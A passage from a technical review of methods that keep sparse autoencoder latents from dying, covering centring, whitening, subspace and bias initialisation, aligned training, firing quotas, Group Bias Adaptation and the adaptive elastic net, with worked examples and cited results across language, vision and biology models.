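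Gao and colleagues found that the logarithm of activation frequency roughly follows a bell curve among live latents, so the frequencies themselves differ by large factors. They saw no separate cluster of ultra-rare latents like the one Bricken and colleagues found. Gao and colleagues point out that a frequency of 10⁻⁷ is in effect the minimum, because AuxK starts to train latents that fall below it. AuxK therefore leaves the distribution above that minimum unchanged.

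It doesn't reduce overuse either. In the GPT-2 autoencoders that Gao and colleagues inspected, the two most frequent latents always tracked a token's position in the text and fired on about 40% and 35% of tokens. A rule for equalizing use would raise both thresholds until these latents fired thousands of times less often.

Revival has an advantage over a gain or a threshold because it gives a latent something useful to learn. Perrinet's gain helps a neglected atom win more inputs but doesn't identify which inputs need another atom. Resampling and AuxK direct dead latents toward what the live ones have failed to reconstruct. In the two-atom example both approaches give the same result, because the neglected input is also the badly reconstructed one. They can differ in a large dictionary, where a latent may be rarely selected because it represents something rare. There may then be no error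 for it to correct.

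## Preventing death through preprocessing and initialisation

Many of the latents that AuxK cannot revive are already dead before the first training update. Better preprocessing or initialisation can keep them alive, usually with almost no extra computation. The simplest change is to subtract the mean activation, which outliers can make large enough to determine whether a latent ever activates.

### Removing the mean

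With mean activation $\mu$ and shared bias $b_{\text{dec}}$, the pre-activation of latent $i$ splits into

$$z_i = w_i \cdot (\mu - b_{\text{dec}}) + w_i \cdot (x - \mu) + b_{\text{enc},i}$$

The first term is the same for every input, and setting $b_{\text{dec}} = \mu$ before training makes it zero for every latent. The encoder biases start at zero, so only the part that varies with the input remains. The decoder adds $b_{\text{dec}}$ back, so subtracting it removes nothing from the reconstruction, and training can still update $b_{\text{dec}}$.

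In the earlier example, a latent's pre-activation had a constant part of −5 and a varying part with a standard deviation of 1, and none of 100,000 inputs could activate the latent. After centring, its pre-activation is positive on about half of them. If all 8,192 latents vary by similar amounts, each enters the top 64 on about one input in 128, or roughly 780 times in 100,000.

The estimate of the mean doesn't have to be exact. If the outlier ratio is 20 and the estimate is off by 5% of the mean's length, the remaining ratio is 1. The formula for latents that ReLU always sets to zero then predicts about one dead latent per 100,000.

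Simon and colleagues compared untrained autoencoders with and without centring. On ESM3, 83% of latents were dead without it and almost none with it. On AlphaFold3, centring lowered the share from 98% to less than 5%. The benefit lasted through training. On artificial data with a ratio of 40, centring cut the reconstruction error by a factor of about ten. The average cosine similarity between each true feature and its most similar learned direction was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without.

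The extra live latents on ESM3 were useful. Simon and colleagues tested 187 biological concepts from a protein database and counted those that at least one latent could predict well.

| Latents | Concepts captured without centring | Concepts captured with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The smallest centred autoencoder captured more concepts than an uncentred one four times its size. Another test scored each latent by the similarity of its most activating inputs, as measured by a separate model. About 5,000 of 8,192 latents had a non-zero score with centring, whereas only about 1,400 were alive without it. Centring left almost no latents dead on this layer, so the other 3,000 or so were probably alive but did not respond to any consistent kind of input.

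Rescaling every token's activation vector to the same length is a poor substitute. On ESM3, it lowered the share of dead units to about 20%, but the autoencoder captured fewer concepts than one trained without preprocessing.

Centring also helps autoencoders that use JumpReLU. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, it cut the share of dead latents from 68% to zero. The share also reached zero on AlphaFold3 and the genome model Evo1, but more than 640 latents were active per input when the target was 64, so those autoencoders were no longer properly sparse.

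Researchers differ on whether to centre activations. Gao and colleagues centred them, while Anthropic's January 2025 recipe starts the shared bias at zero. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) centres activations before training crosscoders, which are relatives of sparse autoencoders that can reconstruct several sets of activations at once. It estimates the mean from 50,000 activations, subtracts it, and divides by the root mean squared norm.

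### When the mean is the wrong centre

A few tokens with enormous activations can pull the mean far from the values of all the other tokens. Suppose nine tokens have the value 1 in some dimension and a tenth has the value 1,001. The mean is 101, and subtracting it moves the nine ordinary tokens to −100, which creates the kind of offset that centring is meant to remove.

The geometric median avoids this. It is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, whereas the mean minimises the total squared distance. In this example it is 1. Weiszfeld's algorithm finds it by starting from a guess $m$ and repeatedly taking a weighted average that gives distant points less weight:

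$$m \leftarrow \frac{\sum_t x_t / \lVert x_t - m \rVert}{\sum_t 1 / \lVert x_t - m \rVert}$$

Simon and colleagues compute it from only 500 tokens. It was close to the mean on 15 of their 19 models, so the choice between the two hardly mattered there. The choice mattered a great deal on the other four, which include the vision model DINOv3 and the language model ModernBERT. The table gives the share of latents that were dead before training, in the layer of each model where the two centres differed most.

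| Model | No centring | Mean | Geometric median |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 57.6% | 91.7% | 0.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 87.6% | 59.0% | 2.3% |
| ModernBERT | 55.1% | 89.0% | 0.0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 34.5% | 88.3% | 0.0% |

Subtracting the mean was worse than doing nothing on three of the four. The geometric median is therefore the safer default.

### Activations that vary in few directions

Centring leaves many latents dead on Evo1. It lowers the share of latents dead at initialisation from 96% to 73%, and about 58% are still dead after training. All the remaining deaths come from losing the TopK competition.

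Evo1's activations have 4,096 dimensions, but four principal components account for 99% of the variance. Principal components are perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the data varies along them. To see why this leaves latents dead, suppose the activations varied along only one direction, with value $s$. Each latent's pre-activation would be $s$ times a fixed weight. The 64 latents with the largest positive weights would be selected whenever $s$ was positive, and the 64 with the most negative weights whenever it was negative. Only 128 of the 8,192 latents could be selected, so 98% would be dead even though every latent had a positive pre-activation on some inputs.

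With a few more directions, more latents can win, but the competition stays uneven. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the variance of latent $i$'s pre-activation is

$$w_i^\top \Sigma\, w_i$$

A latent with little weight on the main components has a small variance, so it rarely outranks the others. On Evo1, the live latents had a median variance 2.9 times that of the dead ones.

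The effective rank measures roughly how many directions the variance is spread across. If component $j$ holds a share $q_j$ of the total variance, the effective rank is $\exp(-\sum_j q_j \ln q_j)$, the same formula as the effective number of units. For the Evo1 layer, it is about 3.

Wang and colleagues apply this formula to singular values, which are proportional to standard deviations, and so get higher effective ranks. For four components with variances of 100, 1, 1 and 1, the effective rank is about 1.2 when computed from variances and 2.2 when computed from singular values, so a cut-off chosen for one can't be used with the other.

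### Whitening

PCA whitening gives the data the same variance in every direction. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) apply this long-standing sparse coding technique to sparse autoencoders in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*.

1. Collect activations, compute their mean $\mu$ and subtract it.
2. Decompose their covariance as $\Sigma = E D E^\top$, where the columns of $E$ are the principal components and the diagonal matrix $D$ holds their variances.
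3. Feed the autoencoder $D^{-1/2} E^\top (x - \mu)$, adding a small constant to each variance to avoid dividing by zero.
4. Multiply the autoencoder's output by $E D^{1/2}$ to return to the original coordinates, and add the mean back.

The covariance of the new inputs is $D^{-1/2} E^\top \Sigma E D^{-1/2}$, which is the identity matrix. Every unit-length encoder vector therefore gives a pre-activation variance of 1, so no latent has an advantage from its direction alone.

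In untrained autoencoders, whitening left no dead latents on any model that Simon and colleagues tested. Partial whitening can be enough. On Evo1, raising each variance to the power $1-\alpha$ left no dead latents once $\alpha$ reached about 0.6. At that value, a variance ratio of 10,000 to 1 shrinks to about 40 to 1. Scaling each original dimension to unit variance only lowered the share of dead latents from 73% to 49%, because the dimensions remain correlated.

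Whitening can also change what the autoencoder learns to reconstruct. If the loss uses the whitened coordinates, it divides the squared error along each component by that component's variance. An error along a component with variance 100 then counts a hundredth as much as an equal error along a component with variance 1. The autoencoder may therefore use latents to represent low-variance directions that contain mostly noise.

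Simon and colleagues attribute the better features that Sarawatula and Klindt found to this reweighting. But Sarawatula and Klindt return the output to the original coordinates before computing the loss, so their errors keep the usual weights. Only the encoding and the sparsity penalty use whitened values. Sarawatula and Klindt say the features improve because whitening makes the sparsest solution more likely to be the correct one, which they illustrate by trying every pair of dictionary angles in a two-dimensional example.

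Whitening was tested on two language models, Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, with the SAEBench benchmark. In a test of how well a single latent can classify text, whitening raised accuracy from about 0.76 to 0.81 for both ReLU and TopK. Reconstruction got slightly worse, with explained variance falling from 0.81 to 0.77 for ReLU and from 0.84 to 0.79 for TopK.

Two other tests remove chosen latents and check whether only the intended concept disappears. Whitening improved the ReLU autoencoders' scores by 54% and 372%, but made no significant difference for TopK. The 372% gain started from a score of only 0.021, and on both tests ReLU autoencoders with whitening still scored below TopK autoencoders without it. The evidence for whitening is therefore strong where low rank kills latents, but weaker for whitening as a general improvement.

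### Starting in the active subspace

Active Subspace Initialization, from Wang and colleagues, changes the starting weights rather than the data. They developed it for the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens in a language model. By their definition, these outputs have an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

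Autoencoders trained on attention outputs also have many more dead latents than those trained on the residual stream. In layer 7 of Llama 3.1 8B, with 32,768 latents and 32 active per input, 90% were dead on the attention output and 7% on the residual stream. Rank can't fully explain how many latents die, though, because in the same set-up 46% were dead on the residual stream of layer 15 and 0.3% on that of layer 23, although the effective ranks were almost equal, at 3,611 and 3,634. Wang and colleagues start the shared bias at zero, so a large input mean may account for some of this difference. They treat the link between rank and death as a correlation whose cause is unresolved.

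The method works as follows.

1. Subtract the mean from a batch of activations and find its main directions of variation.
2. Put the first $d_{\text{init}}$ of them in the columns of a matrix $V$.
3. Draw random decoder vectors and replace each $d_i$ with $V V^\top d_i$, which removes everything outside those directions.
4. Start each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector, then train as usual.

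Training can still move the vectors out of the subspace. Wang and colleagues used $d_{\text{init}} = 768$ for activations with 4,096 dimensions, and values from 256 to 2,048 also worked. Starting in a random subspace of the same size gave worse results, so the choice of directions matters.

The table gives the number of dead latents after training on attention outputs. The last two columns give the reconstruction error, where lower is better.

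| Model and layer | Dead, standard | Dead, AuxK | Dead, active subspace | Error, AuxK | Error, active subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 7 | 25,836 | 98 | 5,308 | 0.298 | 0.289 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 15 | 16,144 | 55 | 4 | 0.322 | 0.317 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 23 | 15,542 | 332 | 27 | 0.202 | 0.201 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8 | 19,048 | 4 | 7 | 0.288 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3-8B, 26 | 16,286 | 66 | 566 | 0.2813 | 0.2809 |

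AuxK left fewer dead latents than the new initialisation in three of the five layers, but the new initialisation gave a lower error in all five. With a million latents, the new initialisation again left more dead latents than AuxK but reconstructed better, which suggests that many of the latents AuxK revives contribute little.

The method made little difference on the residual stream, where the activations already fill most of the space. It also helped little when training began with many active latents and then reduced their number, because the vectors drifted out of the subspace early in training, while many latents were active. For such schedules, Wang and colleagues suggest training on activations reduced to their main components until the autoencoder reaches the target sparsity, then continuing in the full space.

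The method is also poorly suited to extreme cases such as Evo1. Simon and colleagues found that a 768-dimensional subspace still contained the one or two components that dominated the competition. Only $d_{\text{init}} = 1$ or 2 produced few dead latents, but at those settings thousands of latents all started on one line or in one plane.

The network's own weights can also supply starting directions. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) does this for transcoders, which predict a layer's output from its input. Each encoder vector starts near the input direction of one of the layer's neurons, with 10% random noise, and the decoder starts at zero. Training reached the same loss faster and left fewer dead latents than with standard random initialisation. In some of the runs with standard initialisation, latents that didn't match a neuron had barely moved from their starting directions,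 so a poor starting direction could persist through training.

### Starting every latent at a chosen firing rate

Anthropic's January 2025 recipe leaves the encoder directions random and sets each encoder bias so that its latent fires on a fraction $10{,}000/m$ of a sample of inputs, where $m$ is the number of latents. With a million latents, each fires on 1% of inputs, and about 10,000 are active on a typical input.

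The recipe uses JumpReLU, so latent $i$ fires when $w_i \cdot x + b_i$ exceeds its threshold $\theta_i$. To make it fire on a share $p_{\text{start}}$ of inputs, the bias must be

$$b_i = \theta_i - Q_i(1 - p_{\text{start}})$$

where $Q_i(u)$ is the value that $w_i \cdot x$ stays below on a share $u$ of inputs. Suppose $\theta_i$ is 0.1, the target is 1%, and the varying part of $w_i \cdot x$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a constant part of −5 exceeds −2.67 on 1% of inputs, so its bias is 2.77. A latent with a constant part of +5 gets a bias of −7.23. Both now fire equally often, although without the correction one would almost never fire and the other almost always would.

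The bias cancels the constant part, so there is no need to compute the mean. It also adjusts for how much each latent's input varies, so latents that respond only to low-variance directions initially fire at the same rate as the others. This wouldn't be enough with TopK, where latents whose inputs vary more would still tend to have the largest pre-activations.

Földiák's adaptive thresholds reached such a level step by step before learning began. Anthropic computes it directly, so its initialisation is in effect a homeostatic threshold applied once. After that, nothing keeps the latents at their initial firing rate. Training adjusts the biases to reduce the loss, as it does the other weights, and the sparsity penalty rises steadily from zero throughout training, which pushes firing rates down. Each latent therefore gets many updates early on, before it has to compete with other latents in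 a sparse code.

Anthropic believes this initialisation is important for avoiding dead latents, but says it hasn't extensively tested each choice separately. The same recipe includes the pre-act loss, which also keeps latents alive, so the contribution of the biases is unknown.

### Constraining the encoder and decoder

Even latents that start well can die during training. Michał Brzozowski and Neo Christopher Chung proposed *Aligned Training* in May 2026 to prevent this by tying each latent's encoder vector to its decoder vector through one constraint:

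$$w_i \cdot d_i = 1$$

The idea comes from an autoencoder with one latent, one input and no biases. Perfect reconstruction requires $x = (w \cdot x)\,d$, so $x$ must be a multiple of $d$, and substituting $x = c\,d$ gives $w \cdot d = 1$. Brzozowski and Chung found that $w \cdot d$ clusters around two values in ordinary autoencoders. Many latents are well aligned, while others have a product near zero. The well-aligned latents were more likely to reappear in a separately trained autoencoder (a correlation of 0.65) and somewhat easier to interpret (0.32).

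To enforce the constraint, training adjusts a free vector $v_i$ and computes the encoder vector from it:

$$w_i = v_i + \frac{1 - v_i \cdot d_i}{\lVert d_i \rVert^2}\, d_i$$

With $d_i$ = (0.6, 0.8) and $v_i$ = (1, 0), the product $v_i \cdot d_i$ is 0.6. Adding 0.4 times $d_i$ gives $w_i$ = (1.24, 0.32), whose product with $d_i$ is 1. The encoder vector can still differ from the decoder vector in every direction perpendicular to $d_i$, which helps it tell similar features apart. Forcing the two vectors to be identical also reduced deaths in their experiments, but it made reconstruction worse. Gao and colleagues start the two as copies but leave them free to diverge.

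Brzozowski and Chung trained autoencoders on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B with 50 million tokens. In ReLU autoencoders with about 4,000 latents, the constraint cut the share of dead latents from about 20% to near zero on both models and improved reconstruction. It also reduced deaths in TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders with about 65,000 latents, and in a run on Gemma with ten times as much data. The constraint also made separately trained autoencoders more alike. In a test that removes an unwanted concept from a classifier, it helped consistently on Pythia, but on Gemma standard training was slightly better when few latents were active.

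These results come from two fairly small language models. The constraint also doesn't guarantee that a latent stays alive. Suppose $d_i$ = (1, 0) and $w_i$ = (1, −0.5), which satisfy the constraint. If the second entry of every input is about 100, it adds about −50 to the latent's pre-activation every time, and the latent may never fire. A very negative encoder bias would have the same effect. The new formula also gives no gradient to a latent that doesn't fire on any input. Aligned training therefore complements centring but can't replace it when the outlier ratio is high.

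### Choosing from the outlier ratio and effective rank

A single batch of activations is enough to estimate both the outlier ratio and the effective rank. Centring is essential when the outlier ratio is high. Starting the shared bias at the geometric median takes almost no computation, so it is a sensible default for any model, even though centring changes little when the ratio is low.

The effective rank after centring helps to decide whether centring is enough. The table shows the share of latents that never entered the top 64 before training, in the layer of each model where centring worked least well. Simon and colleagues measured rank here from variances, after normalising each token.

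| Model | Effective rank, as a share of dimensions | Dead without centring | Dead with centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo1 | 0.07% | 95.9% | 73.0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 0.12% | 74.6% | 23.5% |
| DINOv2-L | 1.30% | 55.8% | 2.3% |
| ESM3 | 1.44% | 98.9% | 20.8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1.80% | 61.4% | 0.0% |
| AlphaFold3 | 8.13% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-2 | 45.53% | 32.7% | 0.0% |

Simon and colleagues recommend whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the dimensions. This threshold is a warning sign more than a rule, since centring was enough for DINOv2-L and Stable Diffusion 3.5 in their own results. A direct check is to centre an untrained autoencoder and count the latents that never fire on 100,000 inputs. If many are dead, whitening is the most reliable remedy. For moderately low-rank activations such as attention outputs, Active Subspace Initialization leaves the data and loss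 unchanged.

Neither measurement can predict deaths caused by a high learning rate, a strong sparsity penalty or Adam's oversized steps, because both describe only the activations. If almost no latents are dead at the start of a run but some die later, the training settings are the first thing to change, and SparseAdam or aligned training may help.

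## Controlling firing frequency inside sparse autoencoders

Anthropic's initial biases set each latent's firing frequency only at the start of training. Other methods control it throughout training, as Földiák's thresholds and Perrinet's gains do in sparse coding. Some fix how many inputs in each batch activate each latent. Others keep adjusting the latent's bias or the penalty on its activation.

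### Quotas across a batch

TopK fixes how many latents are active on each input, but not how often each latent is active. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *Winner-Take-All Autoencoders*, did the reverse for autoencoders trained on images. Their method keeps the largest few per cent of each hidden unit's activations across a batch and sets the rest to zero. With a batch of 100 images and a quota of 5%, each unit is active on five images and learns from them.

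Suppose a batch has three inputs and an autoencoder has three latents, with these pre-activations.

| | Latent A | Latent B | Latent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Input 3 | 7 | 3 | 0.5 |

In an example with three latents (A, B and C) and three inputs, TopK with $k$ = 1 selects A for every input, so B and C learn nothing. A quota of one input per latent assigns input 1 to A and input 2 to both B and C. All three latents now learn, but input 3 gets no code.

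Earlier autoencoders used a softer version of the quota, a penalty on the gap between a unit's average activation and a target. Makhzani and Frey objected that the penalty worked only for certain targets and that its strength was hard to set. The penalty is also undefined when the average exceeds 1, which can happen with ReLU.

Makhzani and Frey say that updating every unit in every batch is crucial for avoiding dead filters. But their network applies ReLU before the quota, so a unit can miss its update. If a unit's pre-activation is negative on all 100 images in a batch, its five largest activations are all zero and it gets no gradient.

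On handwritten digits, a linear classifier had an error rate of 1.20% with features from 2,000 units and a quota of 5%, compared with 1.35% with features from a k-sparse autoencoder, which limits the active units per image instead. Large quotas produced very local features, smaller ones produced pen strokes, and very small ones produced features that covered too much of the digit to split it into parts. Makhzani and Frey used the quota only in training and switched to plain ReLU afterwards.

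In *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, Ayonrinde (2024) used quotas in autoencoders trained on the activations of GPT-2 small. He took the idea from mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many subnetworks (experts) and can also leave some experts unused. In a Feature Choice autoencoder, latent $i$ is active on the $m_i$ tokens in the batch that give it the highest pre-activations.

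The quotas don't have to be equal. Ayonrinde found that firing frequencies in published TopK autoencoders roughly followed Zipf's law, under which frequency falls in inverse proportion to rank. He therefore set

$$m_i \propto \frac{1}{i + 6.8}$$

where $i$ is now the latent's rank from most to least used. Take 6,144 latents, a batch of 1,536 tokens and 0.8% of latents active on an average token. The most used latent then gets about 1,440 of the tokens, the hundredth gets about 105 and the least used gets about 2. Equal quotas would give each latent about 12. The Zipf quotas did better than equal ones by more than 10% on a measure of how well the reconstructions preserve the language model's predictions.

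Training has two stages. The first has no quotas and selects latents much as BatchTopK does. It uses AuxK and a similar loss for "dying" latents, which are those in the least-used quarter that fire less than 60% as often as the Zipf curve predicts. The second stage adds the quotas and drops both losses. Each latent's quota depends on its rank by firing frequency, so a latent that rarely fires in the first stage probably gets a small quota in the second.

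Feature Choice left no dead latents and preserved the language model's predictions better than TopK at the same sparsity. But with about 6,000 latents, TopK had no dead latents either, while a standard autoencoder had 9.0% and one with resampling had 5.1%. Ayonrinde also lists zero dead latents for dictionaries of 16 and 34 million latents, but the experiments he describes used at most 24,576. Quotas also need large batches. With 34 million latents and 64 active per token, a batch would need over 500,000 tokens for the average quota to reach one token.

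### Group Bias Adaptation

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) controls frequency through the biases, which makes its method closer to Földiák's. The method, Group Bias Adaptation, divides the latents into groups of equal size, each with its own target frequency. By default there are ten groups, with targets that decrease by a constant ratio from 10% to 0.1%. Chen and colleagues chose a range of targets because a single target could suppress rare features or overwhelm common ones.

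Gradient descent trains all the other parameters but leaves the latents' biases alone. A separate rule changes the biases every 50 steps, using two numbers for each latent from the tokens since the last change. One is its firing frequency $p_i$. The other is $r_i$, its highest pre-activation, or zero if it never fired. If $p_0$ is the target of the latent's group, the rule is

$$b_i \leftarrow \max(b_i - 0.01\, r_i,\; -1) \quad \text{if } p_i > p_0$$

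$$b_i \leftarrow \min(b_i + 0.01\, \bar r,\; 0) \quad \text{if } p_i < 10^{-6}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average of $r_i$ over the latents in the group that fired. A silent latent has no positive pre-activation of its own to set the size of the step, so it borrows one from its group.

Consider a latent in the 0.1% group. Its bias starts at zero, its pre-activations vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.025, and the highest is 0.1. It fires on half of all tokens, so the first update lowers its bias by 0.001. That also lowers its highest pre-activation to 0.099, and the next update lowers the bias by 0.00099. If its weights stay the same, the latent's frequency falls below 10% after 39 updates and below 0.1% after 148, when the bias is −0.077. At 50 steps per update, that takes 7,400 of the roughly 98,000 training steps. (Chen and colleagues also list a buffer of 40,000 tokens, which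 would fill in about five steps, so the real interval may have been shorter.)

Each downward step removes only 1% of the highest pre-activation, so it can't silence the latent on the tokens just measured, but changes in the weights can. If they leave the latent's highest pre-activation at −0.01 and the group average $\bar r$ is 0.05, each update raises the bias by 0.0005, and the latent fires again after 21 updates.

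The lower limit of −1 on the bias lets a latent fire more often than its target if it represents a very common feature, and several latents in the experiments fired on more than 10% of tokens. It also interrupts a loop in which the rule lowers a latent's bias, training enlarges its weights to compensate, and the rule lowers the bias again. The upper limit of zero keeps latents from firing on inputs that don't match their weights. It also prevents the rule from reviving a latent whose pre-activations are all negative even with a bias of zero. A large mean activation kills latents in this way, so the method still depends on the shared bias to centre the data.

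### How the rule differs from Földiák's

Averaged over inputs, Földiák's rule changes a unit's threshold in proportion to $p_i - p_0$, so it corrects units that fire too rarely as well as those that fire too often, and it corrects larger errors more. Group Bias Adaptation leaves a latent's bias unchanged when its frequency is between $10^{-6}$ and the target. Because the rule measures frequency over fewer than a million tokens, only a latent that never fired on those tokens can fall below $10^{-6}$. The target is therefore an upper limit, and the only latents the rule makes more active are silent ones.

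The results on the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B suggest that most latents stay well below this ceiling. If all 66,000 latents fired at their targets, about 1,600 would be active on each token. Group Bias Adaptation probably had only about 300 active, because Chen and colleagues found that its reconstruction error was similar to that of TopK with 300 active latents, and that the two methods performed about equally at the same sparsity.

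The size of the correction also differs, because in Group Bias Adaptation it depends on how strongly the latent responds. A latent firing at twice its target frequency gets the same correction as one firing at a hundred times its target if their highest pre-activations are equal.

A rule that corrects frequency in both directions exists for mixture-of-experts models, where DeepSeek introduced it to spread tokens evenly among experts. *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026) uses it for attention heads, of which only a few process each token. The model picks the heads with the highest $s_i + b_i$, where $s_i$ is head $i$'s score for the token, but weights their outputs by $s_i$ alone. After each batch, the bias changes by

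$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + \eta\, \text{sign}(\bar c - c_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the number of tokens that went to head $i$ and $\bar c$ is the average over all heads. If an underused head trails an overused one by 0.02 and $\eta$ is 0.001, their biases close the gap in ten batches. As in Perrinet's methods, the correction affects selection but not the value passed on.

The step is the same size for large and small imbalances. *ID Balancing* (2026) points out that a fixed step cannot both respond quickly and settle precisely, and argues for corrections that grow with the error. Földiák's rule and DeSieno's conscience already used such corrections.

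The same rule would be easy to add to a TopK autoencoder, with pre-activations as the scores. Perrinet's gain would also be easy to add, though none of the autoencoder methods described here uses a gain. Activation vectors differ greatly in length between tokens, so a gain, which has the same effect at every scale, might suit them better than an added bias.

### What the recovery theorem proves

Chen and colleagues also prove that a simplified version of their method recovers the true features of artificial data. Among other main conditions, the theorem assumes that each input is a sum of a few features with positive coefficients and that the features point in random directions.

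- Two features seldom appear together. With $n$ features, the share of one feature's inputs that also contain another must be far below $1/\sqrt{n}$.
- All features are about equally common, and each has a reasonably large coefficient on some of its inputs.
- The autoencoder has many more latents than there are features.
- The bias is negative and within a certain range.

Under these conditions, with high probability, each feature gets its own latent pointing in almost exactly the same direction, within a number of training steps that doesn't grow with problem size.

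The proof assumes a constant bias, so it doesn't cover the adaptation. Chen and colleagues argue that this simplification doesn't matter, because the pre-activations in their model keep nearly the same normal distribution throughout training, so a constant bias gives a constant firing frequency. This is true for the artificial data, but in a real language model the distribution of a latent's pre-activations changes during training, which is why the bias is adapted.

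The proof also makes each latent's output so small that the latents learn independently. No latent then has any reason to avoid a feature that another has already learned, so the theorem needs enough random starting directions for every feature to have a good match by chance. The required number is roughly

$$n\left(\frac{1}{p_0}\right)^{s}$$

when each input contains $s$ features of equal strength. For 384 features, a target frequency of 1% and three features per input, that is 384 million latents. In simulations with outputs of normal size, Chen and colleagues needed at most about three latents per feature. Once a latent has learned a feature, it removes that feature from the reconstruction error, and the other latents turn to something else.

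The theorem is more useful for choosing target firing frequencies. In the analysis, a latent can learn a feature of frequency $f$ if its target is above $f$ and below roughly $\sqrt{f}$. For a feature that appears on one token in 10,000, the target should therefore be between 0.01% and roughly 1%. This supports giving the groups a wide range of targets, since no single target suits both common and rare features.

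Results were consistent with this in simulations where half the features were rarer than the rest. With a single target, the method recovered far fewer of the rare features once they were less than 0.3 times as common as the others. With several groups, it still recovered a good part of them when they were less than 0.1 times as common. The groups gave no clear advantage when the features differed in strength instead of frequency.

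### Results on Qwen2.5-1.5B

Chen and colleagues trained autoencoders with 66,000 latents on the outputs of three layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 100 million tokens of computer code or Wikipedia text. They compared methods by reconstruction error at the same average number of active latents. Group Bias Adaptation did about as well as TopK and clearly better than an L1 penalty. In every experiment, it also did better than its single-group version.

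The default settings needed little adjustment. Results were stable with at least ten groups and a highest target between 10% and 50%, but a highest target of 5% raised the error. The activation function mattered more. With ReLU, a lower bias also makes the latent's output smaller, so more latents have to be active to compensate. Chen and colleagues therefore used a form of JumpReLU that leaves the bias out of the output.

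Each method was trained three times from different random starts to check how many latents reappeared in all three runs. TopK was the least consistent. The L1 penalty was more consistent than Group Bias Adaptation in three of four comparisons, the exception being the 0.05% of latents with the highest activations.

These results show that controlling the biases directly increases reconstruction error little or not at all compared with TopK. They are weaker evidence about dead latents, because the comparison reports error, sparsity and consistency but not the share of dead latents for any method.

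### Correlated features and the adaptive elastic net

Chaudhry and colleagues blame dead latents on correlated features. Suppose two atoms are 10 degrees apart and an input of length 1 lies between them, 2 degrees from the first. An exact code uses coefficients of 0.80 and 0.20. If the input turns 6 degrees towards the second atom, the coefficients swap. The input moves by about 0.1, while the code moves by about 0.85, roughly eight times as far. If the atoms were at right angles, the two distances would be equal.

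The L1 penalty shrinks the coefficients but doesn't reduce this sensitivity while both atoms remain active. A sparse autoencoder has to produce the code with one matrix multiplication, so it would need very large weights to follow such rapid changes. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that training instead pushes the pre-activations of the unstable latents below zero, where they stay.

Their remedy, the adaptive elastic net autoencoder, minimises

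$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i w_i |a_i| + \lambda_2 \sum_i a_i^2$$

The last term, an L2 penalty, limits how sensitive the code is to the input. With the weights $w_i$ held constant, the best code can't move more than $1/(2\sqrt{2\lambda_2})$ times as far as the input. In the Llama experiments $\lambda_2$ is 0.0001, so the limit is about 35, more than four times the sensitivity in the example.

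The weights $w_i$ depend on past activity. If $\bar a_i$ is a running average of latent $i$'s activation, and $\bar a_{\text{ref}}$ is the mean of these averages over the most active 5% of latents, the weight in the Llama experiments is

$$w_i = \sqrt{\frac{\bar a_{\text{ref}}}{\bar a_i + 10^{-5}}}$$

with limits of 0.01 and 10. A latent whose average activity equals the reference has a weight of 1. One with a hundredth of that activity has a weight of 10, so it pays ten times the penalty for the same activation.

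This reweighting is the reverse of homeostasis, because a latent that fires rarely gets a heavier penalty, which makes it fire even less. Chaudhry and colleagues acknowledge this when they introduce the formula, and they keep all the weights at 1 early in training so that useful latents don't die before they have learned anything. Their theory also relies on the heavy penalty to eliminate spurious latents and leave the real ones without shrinkage. But when they explain their results, they write that active latents get the heavier penalty and underused ones the lighter, which is the opposite of what the formula does, and they credit this with spreading activity more evenly. Unless the code differs from the formula, the reweighting can't explain why fewer latents die.

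The L2 term is a better candidate for keeping latents in use. Suppose two latents have almost the same decoder vector. The L2 term adds $4\lambda_2$ to the loss if one has an activation of 2 and the other is inactive, but only $2\lambda_2$ if both have an activation of 1. The L1 penalty is the same in both cases if their L1 weights are equal. The L2 term therefore favors spreading activity across similar latents, which keeps more of them in use. Chaudhry and colleagues got codes with more than 200 active latents when they used the L2 term without reweighting, and training often collapsed to almost no active latents when they used reweighting without the L2 term. Both results fit the idea that the L2 term keeps latents active and the reweighting turns them off.

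The period of equal weights may help too, but only by postponing the harm from the reweighting. A bigger difference from TopK is that the adaptive elastic net has no fixed limit on the number of active latents. A ReLU latent with a random starting direction fires on about half of all inputs if the mean is small, so most latents can learn before the penalty reduces how many are active. TopK with $k$ = 128 and 131,072 latents lets only about one latent in a thousand fire on each input from the first step. The TopK autoencoders in the comparison also had no AuxK or resampling, so their death rates are higher than in normal use of TopK.

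The table gives results for two language models, with 4,096 latents for Pythia 70M and 131,072 for Llama 3.1 8B. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures.

| Model | Active latents, about | Dead, TopK | Dead, adaptive elastic net | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, adaptive elastic net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 16 | 2.3% | 6.6% | 0.68 | 0.63 |
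| Pythia 70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Pythia 70M | 128 | 12.0% | 3.1% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64 | 80.2% | 45.0% | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.66 | 0.47 |

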